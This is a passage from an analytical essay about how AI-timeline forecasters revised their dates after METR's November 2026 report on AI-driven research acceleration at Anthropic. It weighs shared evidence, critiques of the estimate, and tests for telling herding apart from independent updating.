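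The evidence behind the estimate is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

METR published the report on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland and colleagues said they expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, and gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They named METR's report as their biggest single source. They calculated from it that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would have. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4 percent even in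 the group's most aggressive forecast.

They supported the new date with several methods.

| Method | Date for AI able to replace the best human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Keep only the runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent pace of improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
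| Extend the speed-up that workers report, relative to a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that workers report, over time | Mid-2028 |

The five methods give similar dates, but they are not independent. One uses METR's estimate directly, another uses figures from the company that METR studied, and two use workers' opinions of their own productivity. If Anthropic's recent progress turns out to be unusual or temporary, several of the dates will be too early for the same reason.

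A measurement also deserves some suspicion when it is surprising. If a forecaster had given a speed-up of this size a 4 percent chance beforehand, and thinks that without one METR's estimate would still come out this high 5 percent of the time, the chance that the speed-up is real is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05), or 45 percent. Lifland and colleagues had other evidence too, so their figure could reasonably be higher. But everyone who accepted METR's estimate took the same risk that it was wrong.

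On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its forecast for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Sentinel does not appear to have published a full explanation. Croxton emphasises that AI is speeding up AI research, which METR's report was also about, so the two groups may well have relied on some of the same evidence.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many other people reconsidering their timelines in response to METR, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thought some were overreacting and others were making changes they should have made months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying similar things. Mowshowitz put the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 percent.

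A later reply shows how an assumption can spread from one analysis to the next. Karthik Tadepalli had published an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it, but he withdrew much of that support in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR had ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a major cause, but had not ruled out faster growth in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli and Cotra had both calculated AI's contribution by assuming that computing power for experiments had grown at its usual rate. However, a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of that computing power would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

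They had also both used informal polls in which Anthropic's staff reported, with emoji reactions, how much faster AI made their work. The reported speed-up reached 12 times in October. METR had treated these polls as very loose evidence. Tadepalli's first analysis assumed a speed-up of seven times, but Tadepalli later calculated that this would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues, or 30 percent of their team's computing power, to keep using the latest AI instead of an older model. By Tadepalli's calculation, this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

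Progress may still have accelerated despite these objections, and Tadepalli still thinks AI contributed. The comparison between the companies is also imperfect, because the OpenAI researchers were comparing new AI with older AI, while the polls may have prompted Anthropic's staff to think of working without AI. But METR (2026) had warned in May, in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Analysts who use the same poll will share its errors, even if each does the arithmetic independently.

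Tadepalli's other main objection is that METR's report gives people who expect superintelligence much later little reason to change their dates. METR measured progress towards automating AI research. These people often accept that such automation may come soon, but think that AI will then need data from the outside world that it cannot gather quickly. The report contains no evidence on that point.

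### Telling herding from a response to the same news

Good forecasters should all change their minds when important evidence appears. Several would have revised their forecasts in the same week even if each had read METR's report without consulting the others, so the November revisions are not in themselves evidence of herding.

Suppose three forecasters give AI a 10, 20 and 40 percent chance of reaching some milestone in 2027. On the same day, each independently decides that a new report doubles the odds, so their forecasts rise to 18, 33 and 57 percent. All three have moved in the same direction, but the gap between the highest and lowest has grown from 30 points to 39. If they had instead ignored the report and moved halfway towards their average of 23 percent, the highest forecast would have fallen and the gap would have halved.

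Real forecasters may do both at once, so separating the two requires more than the dates of their announcements.

| Observation | If forecasters follow one another | If they respond separately to the same news |
|---|---|---|
| Private forecasts made before seeing other people's | Change little until others' forecasts appear | Change as soon as the news appears |
| Stated reasons and sources | Mainly other people's dates | The news itself, with different judgments of its importance |
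| Spread and accuracy | Spread shrinks, but the pooled forecast does not improve | Spread may grow or shrink, and the pooled forecast improves if the news is sound |
| Direction of later revisions | High forecasts tend to fall towards the earlier consensus, and low ones to rise | The earlier consensus does not predict the direction |

This test needs private forecasts from people who have not seen forecasts published elsewhere. LEAP and the tournament both collected private forecasts about AI, but neither kept participants away from published ones. The timing of METR's publications partly solves this problem. METR reported the time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model three days before LEAP's spring survey closed, so the Forecasting Research Institute could compare answers from before and after that date. The five days in November between METR's report and the AI Futures Project's update would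 have been even more useful, because anyone who revised a forecast then could have been responding to METR but not to the new dates from Lifland and colleagues.

Forecasters' stated reasons are easier to find. Lifland and colleagues give theirs, and LEAP and the tournament collected written explanations. These records show that many forecasters rely on the same evidence, but not how much they also defer to each other. A forecaster can read that a respected colleague now says 2027, become more confident in an early date, and then cite METR as the reason.

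The tournament's superforecasters came to agree more closely on AI timelines, but nobody can yet say whether their pooled forecast became more accurate. Comparing private forecasts of next year's benchmark scores with forecasts revised after exchanging information would show this sooner.

LEAP records the same people's answers over time, so it already has the data for the last test in the table. But answers can move toward the consensus by chance, even if forecasters never see it. Someone who carelessly enters 80 percent when they believe 50 will probably give a lower figure next time, and low answers tend to rise for the same reason. To isolate the effect of the consensus, the institute would have to show it to a randomly chosen half of the panel and compare their revisions with those of the other half.

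Repeated revisions in one direction can suggest that a forecaster is responding too slowly to new evidence, because nobody should be able to predict which way a consistent forecaster will move next. The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier three times, slightly in August and by much more in November, after a first move in April. If either direction were equally likely each time, three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence that the group had been responding too slowly. Including other groups that moved their dates earlier in 2026 would not strengthen it much, because they were reacting to many of the same events.
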